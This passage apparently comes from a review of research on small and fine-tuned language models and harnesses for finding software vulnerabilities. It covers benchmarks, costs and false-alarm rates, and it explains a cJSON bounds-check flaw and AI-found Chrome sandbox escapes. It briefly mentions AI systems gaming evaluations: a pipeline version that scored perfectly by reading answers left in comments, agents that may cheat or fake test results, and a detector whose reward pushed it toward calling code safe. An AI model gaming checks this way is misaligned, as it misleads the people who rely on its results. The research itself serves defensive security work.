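The setting T moves the scores closer together or further apart without changing which answer scores highest. If T is 1 and the logits are 1 for yes and 2 for no, yes gets a score of 0.27.

On a gaming graphics card, Intern-Decision-4B takes about 44 milliseconds to answer three questions about a short text. Its 17,880 training examples include sorting news articles, choosing tools for an AI agent and playing simple games. Zhu and colleagues list no training sources about vulnerabilities, so most of the model's skill with code probably comes from Qwen3.5-4B, the general model it was built on.

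This way of reading an answer saves time but doesn't seem to improve accuracy. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 papers from the first nine days after Jev's release and finds no accuracy advantage over older methods that also read label probabilities. The clearest gains were in speed and cost.

The scores aren't reliable probabilities either. In one of De Wachter and colleagues' evaluations, a model's average score was 0.35, although only 0.5% of the functions were vulnerable.

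### A weak detector

The team first tested the model on its own, with 71 vulnerable C and C++ functions, their repaired versions, and 200 benign functions. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

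Intern-Decision-4B scored 0.73 against the benign functions, but only 0.56 against the repaired ones. In the 71 comparisons between a vulnerable function and its own repair, the model gave the higher score to the vulnerable version 30 times and to the repaired version 25 times. The other 16 were ties.

A bug in cJSON, a library for reading the JSON data format, shows why this is hard. NVD's *CVE-2025-57052 Detail* describes it as a way to bypass the library's array bounds checks. The affected function converts text into an array position and is supposed to stop at the first character that isn't a digit. It checks that each character is at least "0", but checks only the first character against the upper limit of "9". It therefore converts "1a" to position 59 instead of returning an error.

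The fix only replaces a 0 with the word "position". Intern-Decision-4B scored the flawed version 0.307 and the repaired one 0.294. The order is right, but the difference is far too small for a reviewer to act on. The two versions share almost all of their text, and the model seems to score how risky the code looks overall.

Larger models have similar trouble. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave 68 models pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. Of these models, 64 gave both versions the same verdict more often than chance would. Claude Opus 4.8 judged both versions correctly in 18% of 1,000 pairs and called both vulnerable in 53%. The much smaller Qwen3-8B judged both correctly in 21%, but it got both wrong in 11%, compared with 2% for Opus. None of these models had a harness for searching the rest of the project,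 which had helped small models recognise the repaired FreeBSD file.

Cichoń and Dmitruk also asked six small open-weight models for a yes/no score without any text, much as a decision model works. The vulnerable version scored higher in 45% to 55% of pairs. A simple classifier trained on the same models' internal activity ranked about 81% of pairs correctly, so this activity contains useful information missing from the yes/no score. However, the classifier partly detects the code that a repair adds, which isn't quite the same as detecting a flaw.

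Function length may account for some of the 0.73. *Cyber-JEV* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on 7,270 functions and found an AUC of 0.743. Ranking the same functions by length alone gave 0.688, because long functions are more often vulnerable. But ranking by length usually puts a repaired function above the flawed original, since most repairs make the function longer. The paper raised the AUC to 0.814 by training five copies of Qwen3.5-4B on vulnerable functions and their repairs and averaging the scores, but even then the flawed version scored higher in only 48% of pairs.

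### Ranking instead of classifying

A scanner can use scores to classify functions, reporting every one above a threshold as vulnerable. It can also use them just to rank functions, so that a reviewer reads the highest-scoring ones first.

Intern-Decision-4B would be nearly useless as a classifier. With a threshold of 0.5, it caught 15% of the vulnerable functions and flagged 6% of the benign ones. If one function in 200 is vulnerable, it would report about 8 real bugs and 600 false ones per 10,000 functions. Thresholds also failed repeatedly during the campaign. In one case, a cutoff taken from a published value silently removed two of eight known bugs.

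Ranking is an easier task for the model. A queue normally contains only the current version of a function, so the model doesn't need to tell a function from its patched version. It still has to distinguish dangerous code from code that only looks dangerous, but a mistake wastes some of a reviewer's time instead of hiding a bug permanently, provided the reviewer eventually reads that far down the queue.

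De Wachter and colleagues measured the benefit of ranking in two ways. First, they drew 75 public CVEs at random from projects where their campaign had no confirmed findings, and restored each project to its state just before the fix. They ran the harness and checked whether the vulnerable function came near the top of the project's queue. Second, they took 51 queues from the campaign, containing 78 confirmed bugs, and compared the model's order with random order.

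| Functions read per queue | CVEs found, model's order | CVEs found, random order | Campaign bugs found, model's order | Campaign bugs found, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 7.0 | 24 | 3.2 |
| 25 | 16 | 11.1 | 32 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 17 | 13.4 | 37 | 9.5 |

The model's order was 1.3 to 1.4 times as good as random order on the public CVEs, and 7.5 times as good for the top ten functions on the campaign's queues.

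The main reason for the difference is that reviewers had read the campaign's queues in the model's order. A bug near the bottom of a queue was unlikely to be among the 78, because probably nobody got that far. The team had also picked queues that contained at least one confirmed bug. De Wachter and colleagues therefore call 7.5 a biased upper bound. Another of their results suggests that the bias is large. Among the candidates reviewers read, the model hadn't ranked real bugs above false alarms. On average, confirmed bugs were 14% of the way down the queue, and rejected candidates were 12% of the way down.

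The CVE test avoids this bias, although it may understate the benefit for long queues. Its queues had a median of only 60 functions, compared with an average of 865 in the campaign, so reading 25 functions at random already finds most of the CVEs in them. But short queues don't fully explain the weak result. A perfect order would have put all 18 CVEs that were in the queues into the top ten, 2.6 times as many as random order, and the model put nine there. The model beat random order by two CVEs in the top ten, which could easily be luck, and by five in the top 25, which probably isn't.

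### Where the harness loses known bugs

If a reviewer read the top 25 functions in each project, the harness would find 16 of the 75 CVEs, a recall of 21%. Most of the others never reached the model, because the fixed rules flagged the vulnerable function in only 29 of the 75 cases and limits on candidates per project removed 11 of those. The rules flagged 18 of 41 flaws that write outside a buffer, but only 7 of 19 that read outside one.

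Of the 18 CVEs that the model scored, it put 16 in the top 25. Replacing it with a frontier model that ranked perfectly would therefore have added at most two to the top 25. This is good evidence that the model wasn't the bottleneck in this harness. It is weaker evidence about frontier models in general, since one of them could read whole files without a rule first flagging a function.

### The campaign's speed and results

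The search ran on three NVIDIA DGX Spark desktop computers. Each had a list price of about $4,000 at launch and $6,950 a year later. One Spark makes 4.4 decisions a second, and a gaming PC with an RTX 4090 graphics card makes 9.8. Searching a batch of 300 projects for incomplete fixes took 18 minutes, and scoring the batch took another four. At that pace, 4,245 projects would take about five hours.

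De Wachter and colleagues rate 12 of the 187 confirmed bugs as critical, 148 as high severity, 23 as medium and 4 as low, assuming the worst plausible outcome of each. The crashes happened in test programs written for the purpose, so an attacker may not be able to trigger the same faults through the software people install. The total of 187 may therefore shrink, as Anthropic's Firefox total did when Pesoli and colleagues counted only accepted vulnerabilities.

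Outsiders can't check the total yet. The team is still reporting the bugs to maintainers and hasn't named the affected projects.

The campaign found nothing in its most mature and heavily fuzzed targets, which included cryptography and font libraries. No OpenSSL candidate survived triage, although AISLE's full system had found vulnerabilities there. The same approach failed on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. All 61 candidates were false positives. The flaws that matter in those programs usually involve several functions.

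### Which part did the work

De Wachter and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that a well-designed harness matters more than a large model, though they say they didn't test this with a controlled comparison. Their study still allows a rough estimate of how much the harness and the model each contributed.

Choosing projects with little fuzzing seems to have helped a lot. Reviewers kept 20% of the high-scoring leads from those projects, compared with 4% to 12% from projects chosen only for how widely they are used. But the team adjusted the harness during the campaign, so the choice of projects may not explain the whole difference.

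The fixed rules eliminated most candidates and set the upper limit on recall. Their effect on precision is harder to isolate. In one pilot, 2 of 30 randomly chosen candidates with risky length arithmetic were leads. After the test for unsafe memory operations, a minimum score and the model's ranking were applied, 9 or 10 of the top 30 were leads, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rules alone.

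The small model's share of the credit depends on which measure of its ranking is more accurate. If the ranking was 1.4 times as good as random order, reviewers who read the same number of functions in random order would have confirmed about 134 of the 187 bugs. If it was 7.5 times as good, they would have confirmed about 25. The 1.4 figure is probably too low and the 7.5 figure far too high.

A 27-billion-parameter model cost about ten times as much per piece of code as Intern-Decision-4B and ranked code within the filtered queues no better. Combining the two models' scores looked more promising. The team estimated that, if one candidate in 200 were a real bug, the top 25 would contain 2.3 real bugs when ranked by Intern-Decision-4B, 1.6 when ranked by the larger model, and 6.5 when ranked by the combined scores. The team didn't consider the gain proven and never used the combination.

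The stronger coding agents and human reviewers separated the 187 real bugs from the false leads, which the small model couldn't do. De Wachter and colleagues didn't evaluate this stage or record what the agents cost or how long people spent on reviews. They also didn't test a version of the harness that used only small models.

It is unclear whether the cheap search made the bugs cheaper to find. In the best set of projects, reviewers examined about five high-scoring leads for each one they kept. Pesoli and colleagues assume that each check costs $50 to $500, which would put the cost of each surviving lead at $250 to $2,500, though coding agents may have done some of the work for less. De Wachter and colleagues mention an OpenAI run on the Linux kernel in which a frontier model found 948 bugs for about $1,280 each. That price covered both search and validation, and each bug had to yield a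 working attack, a much higher standard than a crash in a test program.

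## Small models trained for one step of the search

Intern-Decision-4B, the model that De Wachter and colleagues used for ranking, had no special training on vulnerabilities. Other teams train small models for a single step of the search, usually by fine-tuning a finished model, which means continuing its training on examples of the new task. If that works well enough, a buyer may be able to get a model that is both cheap and good.

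### Fifteen commands to find a file

The smallest of these models come from the networking company Cisco. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them, with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Each model gets a description of one class of flaw from MITRE's catalogue and read-only access to a project's code. It can run 15 terminal commands, such as searching for a word or printing part of a file. It must then name the files that contain the flaw, or report that there aren't any. It doesn't have to identify the faulty line or explain the flaw.

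All three models start from IBM's open-weight Granite 4.0 models, which score close to zero on this task. Cisco first trained them to imitate worked examples. About 72% of the examples teach security reasoning, and 15% show a model searching code through a terminal. An extra training objective encourages the model to represent similar kinds of terminal output similarly, whichever project the output comes from. The objective helped the smallest model most, raising its score after this stage from 0.021 to 0.108.

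The next stage was reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices that led to better scores more likely. The score depends mainly on naming the right files, with some credit for using the tools correctly, gathering evidence and submitting an answer. The two smaller models learned to search for many terms and submit many files, while the largest learned to read more code and submit fewer files.

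Cisco tested the models on VLoc Bench, a set of 500 tasks from 290 real projects. The main measure is file F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one task, two files of a Python package contained the flaw. GPT-5.5 used all 15 of its commands and named one of the two files and one wrong file, for an F1 of 0.5. Antares followed an outdated module to the actual implementation and named both flawed files. The table gives averages over all 500 tasks. Every language model used the same harness.

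| Scanner | Precision | Recall | File F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 0.310 | 0.221 | 0.229 |
| Antares-3B | 0.303 | 0.221 | 0.223 |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 0.305 | 0.211 | 0.221 |
| Antares-1B | 0.262 | 0.224 | 0.209 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.226 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.190 | 0.153 | 0.152 |
| Antares-350M | 0.136 | 0.178 | 0.135 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.115 | 0.096 | 0.098 |
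| Semgrep's rule-based scanner | 0.091 | 0.155 | 0.086 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.062 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

Antares-3B matches GPT-5.5 and outperforms GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 250 times as many parameters. Antares-3B finished all 500 tasks in about 15 minutes on one data-centre GPU, for less than $1. GLM-5.2 took 50 minutes and cost $12.50, and GPT-5.5 took five hours and cost $141.

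The comparison favours Antares, though, because Cisco trained and tested it in almost the same harness. The general models had no such training, and some seem to have used the harness poorly. GPT-5 scored half as much as the smaller GPT-5 Mini, which is hard to explain by a difference in their knowledge of code.

Vijay and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with no limit on commands. It scored 0.284, clearly better than Antares, but cost $1,658 for the 500 tasks. Extra commands alone probably don't explain the difference, since GPT-5.5 improved only slightly when Cisco allowed it 30 commands and got much worse with 100.

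VLoc Bench also provides little evidence about how models perform on the software in Anthropic's announcement. Of the 500 tasks, 499 involve Go, Java, JavaScript, Python or Rust, so C and C++ are almost absent. Antares-3B scored 0.83 on the 20 tasks with projects under 100 kilobytes. GPT-5.5 was ahead on the 223 tasks with projects over 10 megabytes. An operating-system kernel is far larger than that.

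A more serious gap is that every task contains the flaw the model is looking for. VLoc Bench has a second phase that uses repaired code, but Vijay and colleagues didn't run it. Antares-3B submitted files in 96% of tasks, and Antares-1B in 99.4%. If they did so as often on sound code, nearly every search of it would end in a false report. This matters because Cisco's tool can check a project for many classes of flaw in turn, and the project won't contain most of them.

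The results are also evidence against the claim that the system matters more than the model. With the harness held fixed, training raised the 3-billion-parameter model from near zero to 0.223. Cisco then used an automated method to improve the prompts and settings and allowed 25 commands. Together these changes added only 0.012. However, part of the gain from training came from learning to operate the harness. Antares-3B also did nearly as well as a specialised 4-billion-parameter model at finding the files behind ordinary software bugs, a task it had not trained on. Much of what it learned was therefore probably how to search code rather than how to recognise vulnerabilities.

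### A detector that writes out its reasoning

Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to detect vulnerabilities. Given a function and some surrounding code, the model writes a short analysis, labels the function as vulnerable or not, and names the class of any flaw.

The model is based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its training set contains about 13,000 samples of Python, C and C++ code. Two larger open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, analysed each sample eight times. The researchers kept the shortest analysis that reached the right answer and trained the small model to imitate it, a method called distillation. When every attempt failed, they gave the larger models handwritten advice about that class of flaw and asked again, which yielded about 30% more usable examples. A final round of training on summarised analyses made the model's answers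 shorter and slightly better.

When the team used only repaired versions of vulnerable functions as harmless examples, the model learned shortcuts, so they added ordinary code.

To scan a whole project, the harness maps which functions call which. It then gives the model each function that the program's entry points can reach, along with the code on three randomly chosen paths to that function. The model can retrieve other functions by name, which it learned to do from recordings of OpenAI's o3 working in the same harness.

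On tests with isolated code samples, VulnLLM-R scored higher than o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and both of the models it had learned from. The team then scanned five projects from a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The projects contained 25 known flaws among 8,826 functions. One of them, the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, had two known flaws among 3,347 functions. In the same harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 1,834 of FreeRDP's functions vulnerable, and o3 wrongly flagged 1,057.

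VulnLLM-R raised the fewest false alarms of the three and found a similar number of flaws, though it missed some in the web server Nginx that the larger models caught. Each project took less than an hour on one GPU. The scoring favored models that flag a lot of code, because a flaw counted as found if the model flagged any function that the official fix changed. A scanner that flagged 55% of FreeRDP's functions at random would often get credit for finding a flaw, so the low number of false alarms is a stronger result than the number of flaws found.

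The team also reports 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in five popular projects, but doesn't itemise them.

Writing out the reasoning seems to help the model with unfamiliar flaws. Nie and colleagues also trained a version that gives only the answer. The table shows both versions' F1 for identifying flaws, on the full tests and on classes of flaw absent from the training data. Neither version was trained on Java.

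| Test | With reasoning | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Python, all classes | 0.723 | 0.797 |
| Python, unfamiliar classes | 0.719 | 0.497 |
| C, all classes | 0.737 | 0.784 |
| C, unfamiliar classes | 0.776 | 0.683 |
| Java | 0.870 | 0.727 |

The answer-only version scored higher on the full Python and C tests, so a team that looked only at those scores would have chosen the model that does worse on anything new. The Python test has only 142 samples, so its figures are rough, but the drop from 0.797 to 0.497 is large.

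In another comparison using this method, the larger model still did better on C and C++, with the 32-billion-parameter version scoring 0.683 and the 7-billion-parameter version 0.601. The two scored the same on Java.

### Moving the threshold

A fine-tuned detector can improve its score just by flagging code as vulnerable more or less often, without getting any better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, tested for this on 417 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and their fixes. They fine-tuned three models, with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, on each of five public datasets. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1, on vulnerabilities from before 2025.

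| Version of Llama 3.1 | Vulnerable code flagged | Repaired code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 31.2% | 68.2% |
| Fine-tuned on MegaVul | 22.0% | 77.7% |
| Fine-tuned on PrimeVul | 1.0% | 97.8% |
| Fine-tuned on VDISC | 90.4% | 7.3% |

Each row adds up to roughly 100%, as it would if the model ignored the code and raised alarms at random. Fine-tuning mainly changed how often the model raised them.

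The best of the 15 fine-tuned models, a version of Qwen3-4B, had an overall accuracy of 50.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B had scored 12%, mainly because it declined to answer most of the questions.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* how a standard test can hide the problem. They trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to tell vulnerable functions from unrelated harmless ones. In a similar test, one of the models, Qwen3-8B, caught 84% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless ones. When the harmless functions were instead repaired versions of vulnerable ones, it flagged 97% of the vulnerable functions and 94% of the repaired ones. Changes to the code that didn't affect its security also lowered the five models' F1 scores by 4 to 7 percentage points.

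Huang and colleagues also trained the models to write out their reasoning, and report that this made them more robust. For Qwen3-8B, false alarms on repaired code fell from 94% to 60%, but detection of vulnerable code also fell, from 97% to 63%. The gap between the two rates stayed at about 3 percentage points, so most of the apparent improvement came from the model flagging less code overall. Training on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, without reasoning, worked better, but the gap was still only about 10 points.

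This doesn't contradict the VulnLLM-R results, since recognising an unfamiliar class of flaw is a different skill from recognising a repair. But VulnLLM-R's threshold for reporting a flaw also shifted in an experiment with reinforcement learning. The model started calling more code harmless, apparently because the rewards made that safer than naming the wrong class of flaw. Li, Yu and Wang (2026) report that reinforcement learning beats imitation when the reward depends on identifying the root cause, so the outcome may depend on how the reward is designed.

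Cichoń and Dmitruk's test showed that large general-purpose models also struggle to recognise repaired functions in isolation. The weakness of fine-tuned detectors is therefore a reason to add more checks after the detection step rather than to use a frontier model for it.

### From one model to four modules

The developers of TitanCA, a project of Singapore Management University and Singapore's government technology agency, reached that conclusion after first fine-tuning one model to do the whole job. *TitanCA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model found a reasonable share of vulnerabilities but produced an unmanageable number of false positives. The team then split the work among four modules, which examine code as programmers submit it.

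The Matcher looks for copies of known mistakes. It converts each function into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, searches a database of vulnerable functions for similar lists, and uses a language model to check whether the resemblance is real. It adds confirmed matches directly to the results and sends all other functions to the Filter.

The Filter is a model trained on pairs of analyses of the same code, one well reasoned and one that seems plausible but doesn't support its conclusion. To judge a function, it compares its probability of writing an analysis that calls the code vulnerable with its probability of writing one that calls it safe. If the resulting confidence is below a set threshold, the pipeline drops the function. In tests, this reduced the false-alarm rate from 28% to 20% while keeping recall above 77%.

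Those rates would be far too poor for a detector used on its own. If one function in 200 is vulnerable, the Filter would forward about 38 vulnerable functions and 1,990 harmless ones out of every 10,000.

The Inspector examines the remaining functions in a mock trial. One agent argues that the code is vulnerable, another defends it as the programmer would, a third summarises the arguments and a fourth gives the verdict. This takes several model calls per function. The team originally ran the Inspector alongside the Filter, and cut costs substantially by running the Filter first.

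The Adapter collects false positives from an initial deployment inside an organisation, looks for recurring mistakes and fine-tunes the detection models on corrected examples. This fine-tuning is meant only to stop the system from repeating mistakes on that organisation's code.

The team judges its detectors mainly by F0.3, a version of F1 that gives precision much more weight than recall. It favors precision because, in its experience, developers soon ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. A scanner with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 has an F1 of 0.53 and an F0.3 of 0.74. Swapping the two values leaves F1 unchanged but lowers F0.3 to 0.42.

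For open-source software, TitanCA uses only the first three modules. By March 2026 it had analysed code from more than 127,000 GitHub repositories. The team counts 203 vulnerabilities that maintainers confirmed and fixed, of which 118 had published CVEs. That makes the total more reliable than De Wachter and colleagues' 187 bugs, which outsiders can't yet check.

Zhang and colleagues don't say how many reports maintainers rejected, so the pipeline's precision is unknown. They also don't say how many of the 203 came from the Matcher. If most did, TitanCA's success would be due more to its database of old mistakes than to its trained detector. The article leaves the choice of models to separate papers and includes no comparison with a frontier model. The article is good evidence for dividing up the work, but it doesn't show how small the models can be.

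### What specialisation buys

The clearest benefit is lower running costs, although the savings on a single scan are modest. Running Antares-3B instead of GPT-5.5 on all 500 tasks saves about $140, less than the price of three expert checks at Pesoli and colleagues' lowest rate. Antares-3B's precision is no better than GPT-5.5's, so someone still has to sort through about as many wrong files. The savings matter more to a company that scans its code after every change.

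Local use may be worth more. Some organisations can't send their source code to an outside company, so a model that runs on their own hardware can be useful to them without beating a frontier model. Cisco has released the two smaller Antares models for download but kept the best one, Antares-3B, for internal use. The gap on VLoc Bench is small, with Antares-1B scoring 0.209 and Antares-3B scoring 0.223.

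Better accuracy is the least certain benefit, because none of these studies tested a current frontier model such as Mythos 5.2. Antares has the most recent comparisons, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both date from 2026 but have since been replaced. VulnLLM-R was compared with o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the first half of 2025. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) later ran six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on VulnLLM-R's function-level test and interpreted the results as evidence for specialised models, but those six are no longer current either. Zibaeirad and Vieira tested only one commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini, and Huang and colleagues fine-tuned only small open-weight models.

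As general models improve, developers can improve a specialised model too by repeating its training on a newer base. When Nie and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-8B, which is only slightly larger, the score rose from 0.601 to 0.649 on C and C++ and from 0.730 to 0.798 on Python, but fell from 0.849 to 0.837 on Java.

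## The same model in different harnesses

Retraining a small model can improve its results, and so can improving the harness, the software around it. Several experiments keep the model fixed and change only the harness to measure how much this can help.

### A tiny model and nine planted bugs

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) used LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, a model with only 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers, most of them at Norway's Simula laboratories, wrote a C program of about 550 lines and planted nine bugs in it, each of a different type. They also included safe code that looks dangerous.

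In the first phase of their full pipeline, seven copies of the model with different roles examine the source code, helped by fixed text patterns that match risky code. In the second, a fuzzer runs the program on inputs that the researchers wrote by hand and variations that the model generates, while AddressSanitizer checks for memory errors. The pipeline found all nine bugs in about four minutes on a laptop.

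The team then removed the handwritten inputs, the text patterns and a step that corrected the model's labels. The model now had to write its own fuzzing inputs, and none of them caused a crash. Some contained placeholder text, or the name of a constant where its value should have been. The model also flagged six lines of code as suspicious. Two were planted bugs, and it named the right type of flaw for one of them.

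| Set-up | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 9 of 9 |
| Model alone, counting cited lines | 2 of 9 |
| Model alone, counting crashes | 0 of 9 |

Conventional tools produced nearly all of the full pipeline's findings. Fuzzing exposed seven of the bugs, two of which the text patterns also caught. A search for risky arithmetic found the eighth. The ninth was a set of login details written into the code, which both the model and a simple search found. The pipeline might therefore have found all nine without a language model, and a run without one would show whether it could.

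Riegler and colleagues had also fitted the tools to this program. They developed the pipeline through five versions against the same nine bugs, and added the arithmetic search to catch the last one. One early version got a perfect score by reading the answers in the program's comments. They treat only the gap between the two set-ups as a finding, and do not claim that systems matter more than models, because they never varied the size of the model.

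The experiment is a reason to read Fort's evidence with caution, because a small model's success inside a strong harness may be very weak evidence of the model's own ability.

### A search over harness designs

People usually write harnesses by hand. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery*, had a language model design them instead. Their system, AgentFlow, represents a harness as a network of agents, and can change five things about it:

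- which agents there are, and what each one's job is;
- which agents receive each other's results;
- the prompts and the format of the messages;
- the tools each agent may use;
- whether agents work in sequence or in parallel, and when they retry.

The *Daily Scholar Papers Report* (2026), a digest of new research, describes the search. A quick check discards about a fifth of the proposed designs, for example those in which an agent's prompt refers to information that no other agent supplies. AgentFlow runs the remaining designs on a set of tasks and scores them. The model then reads the records of the failures, which include crash reports and measurements of how much of the program each test reached. From these it infers which part of the harness was at fault and proposes a new design.

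Liu and colleagues ran a search that could change the prompts, the tools and how the agents were connected in a harness for Claude Opus 4.6. On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks, the share of tasks completed rose from 35.2% to 84.3%. Prompts mattered most, since the share reached only 51.8% when the search couldn't change them, compared with 71.9% when it couldn't change the tools and 76.4% when it couldn't change the connections between agents.

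The digest also quotes the paper's broader claim that, with the model held fixed, the design of the harness moves scores on this benchmark from 20% to 80%. Public scores for Opus 4.6 vary much less. Wizwand's *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17* lists eleven harnesses running that model, from Claude Code at 60.9% to AgentFlow at 84.3%. That 23-point range is still large, but AgentFlow leads the runner-up by only 2.9 points, or fewer than three tasks.

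AgentFlow's 49-point rise is so large partly because it started from a poor design. The first phase of the search, which dealt with basic infrastructure, raised the score to 64%, about what Claude Code already scored.

TerminalBench-2 tests general computer work rather than finding vulnerabilities, despite the title of Wizwand's page. AgentFlow's harness also appears to have been tuned on the same 89 tasks used for its final score. *MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which improvements made this way largely disappeared on new tasks.

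### Ten zero-days in Chrome

In its other test, AgentFlow used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and found ten zero-day vulnerabilities in Google's Chrome browser. Two were critical flaws that could let an attacker escape the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. Google's reward programme accepted all ten reports. AgentFlow scored each harness by the number of distinct crashes it produced, so the search didn't depend on a model's assessment of its own findings.

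This is strong evidence that a model anyone can download can find serious flaws in a major browser, a type of software Anthropic had emphasised. It is weaker evidence that scanning is cheap. According to Riegler and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, about nine times as many as GPT-OSS-20b, and the search occupied 192 GPUs for seven days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the search would cost about $65,000, or $6,500 for each zero-day.

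The ten bugs also don't show how much the harness contributed. To find out, somebody would have to run Kimi K2.5 on Chrome in an ordinary harness for the same number of GPU hours.

### Showing the model where requests arrive

Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reports a test on one type of flaw in real web applications, the insecure direct object reference (IDOR). An application with this flaw returns a record to anyone who supplies its ID number, without checking that they are allowed to see it. A scanner can't find the flaw by searching for a dangerous function, because the flaw is a missing check.

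Semgrep's pipeline first lists the application's endpoints, the addresses where it accepts requests, then directs the model to the code that handles them. The other models got only a prompt that explained the flaw and suggested a way to search.

| Model | Harness | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Semgrep's pipeline | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Semgrep's pipeline | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 | Simple harness | 39% |
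| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.7 | Claude Code | 28% |
| MiniMax M3 | Simple harness | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | Probably Codex | 20% |

The pipeline raised GPT-5.5's score by 41 points and Opus 4.8's by about 25. Inside the pipeline, the two models were only 8 points apart. GPT-5.5 scored lower than Opus 4.8 outside the pipeline but higher inside it, so a ranking of models in one harness may not hold in another. GPT-5.5's score outside the pipeline is the least certain, since Semgrep only assumes in its post that the model ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

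The post's headline result was that GLM-5.2 had beaten Claude at finding IDORs, at about $0.17 per flaw. GLM-5.2 is open-weight but not small, with about 750 billion parameters, of which about 40 billion are active. The comparison also changed the harness, because Claude ran in Claude Code and GLM-5.2 didn't. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2 and significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software-engineering test. The win on IDORs therefore probably doesn't reflect a general advantage.

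Two months later, GLM-5.2's lead had mostly disappeared. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) gives new scores on the same benchmark, with the same guided prompt for every model. GLM-5.2 scored 26.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 23.6%. Semgrep warns that results on this task vary from run to run, and GLM-5.2's 12-point drop suggests they vary a lot.

The newer Claude Opus 5 scored 65.6% in that test with only a prompt, slightly better than GPT-5.5 had done in the full pipeline in June. One new generation of model improved results about as much as Semgrep's harness did, at least on this type of flaw. Opus 5 might do better still inside the pipeline.

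### Instructions that reduce false alarms

Ceka and colleagues searched for harnesses that help a model tell a flawed function from its repaired version, the task that most of the small models in AISLE's first tests had failed. A language model repeatedly rewrote a short program that gives each function to the model being tested, the detector, and extracts its verdict. The rewriting model had access to earlier versions' results on 202 pairs of flawed and repaired functions. The detector received one function at a time, with no tools and no other code, so these harnesses are mostly instructions on how to reason.

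A pair counts as correct only if the detector flags the flawed function and accepts the repaired one. Tossing a coin for each function would get 25% of the pairs right. The table shows how much higher the new harnesses scored than a handwritten one on 430 pairs that the search had not used.

| Detector | Model used in the search | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Same | 25.8 |
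| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.7 |
| Inkling-Small | Same | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 8.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Different | 8.4 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | Different | 7.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | Same | 5.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Different | 4.7 |

Every model improved, but larger or more expensive models didn't consistently gain more. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the cheapest models in HoF-Bench, gained the most. Its score almost tripled, from about 14% to 39%, while Opus 5 rose from about 21% to 36%. A cheap model with well-chosen instructions therefore did at least as well as a frontier model on this narrow task.

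DeepSeek had some advantages, though. It used a harness tuned for it over 15 rounds of search, and the reported score comes from the best of five finalists. Opus 5 used a harness tuned for an older model, in a search that stopped after four rounds because the researchers were reaching their subscription limits.

Some of the improvement also came from flagging fewer functions. When Ceka and colleagues gave GPT-4o one of the harnesses tuned for DeepSeek, it flagged 33% of the repaired functions, down from 54%, but only 43% of the flawed ones, down from 57%. The gap between the two rates grew from 3.5 points to 9.5, so GPT-4o got better at telling the versions apart, but its overall accuracy was still only 55%. A harness like this is better suited to triage than to the first search, because later stages don't examine flaws that the first search misses.

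Letting a model run code can improve triage much more than giving it better instructions. The *Daily Scholar Papers Report* describes AnyPoC, a system from the University of Illinois that takes a reported bug and tries to write a test that triggers it. A separate agent reruns the test in a clean environment, because the agent that wrote it may hallucinate a result or cheat. AnyPoC rejected 9.8 times as many false reports as ordinary coding agents did, and produced 1.3 times as many valid tests for real bugs. These ratios don't show how many false reports still got through, but developers have confirmed 105 of the 122 new bugs that AnyPoC found in software such as Firefox, Chromium and OpenSSL.

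### Whole systems in competition

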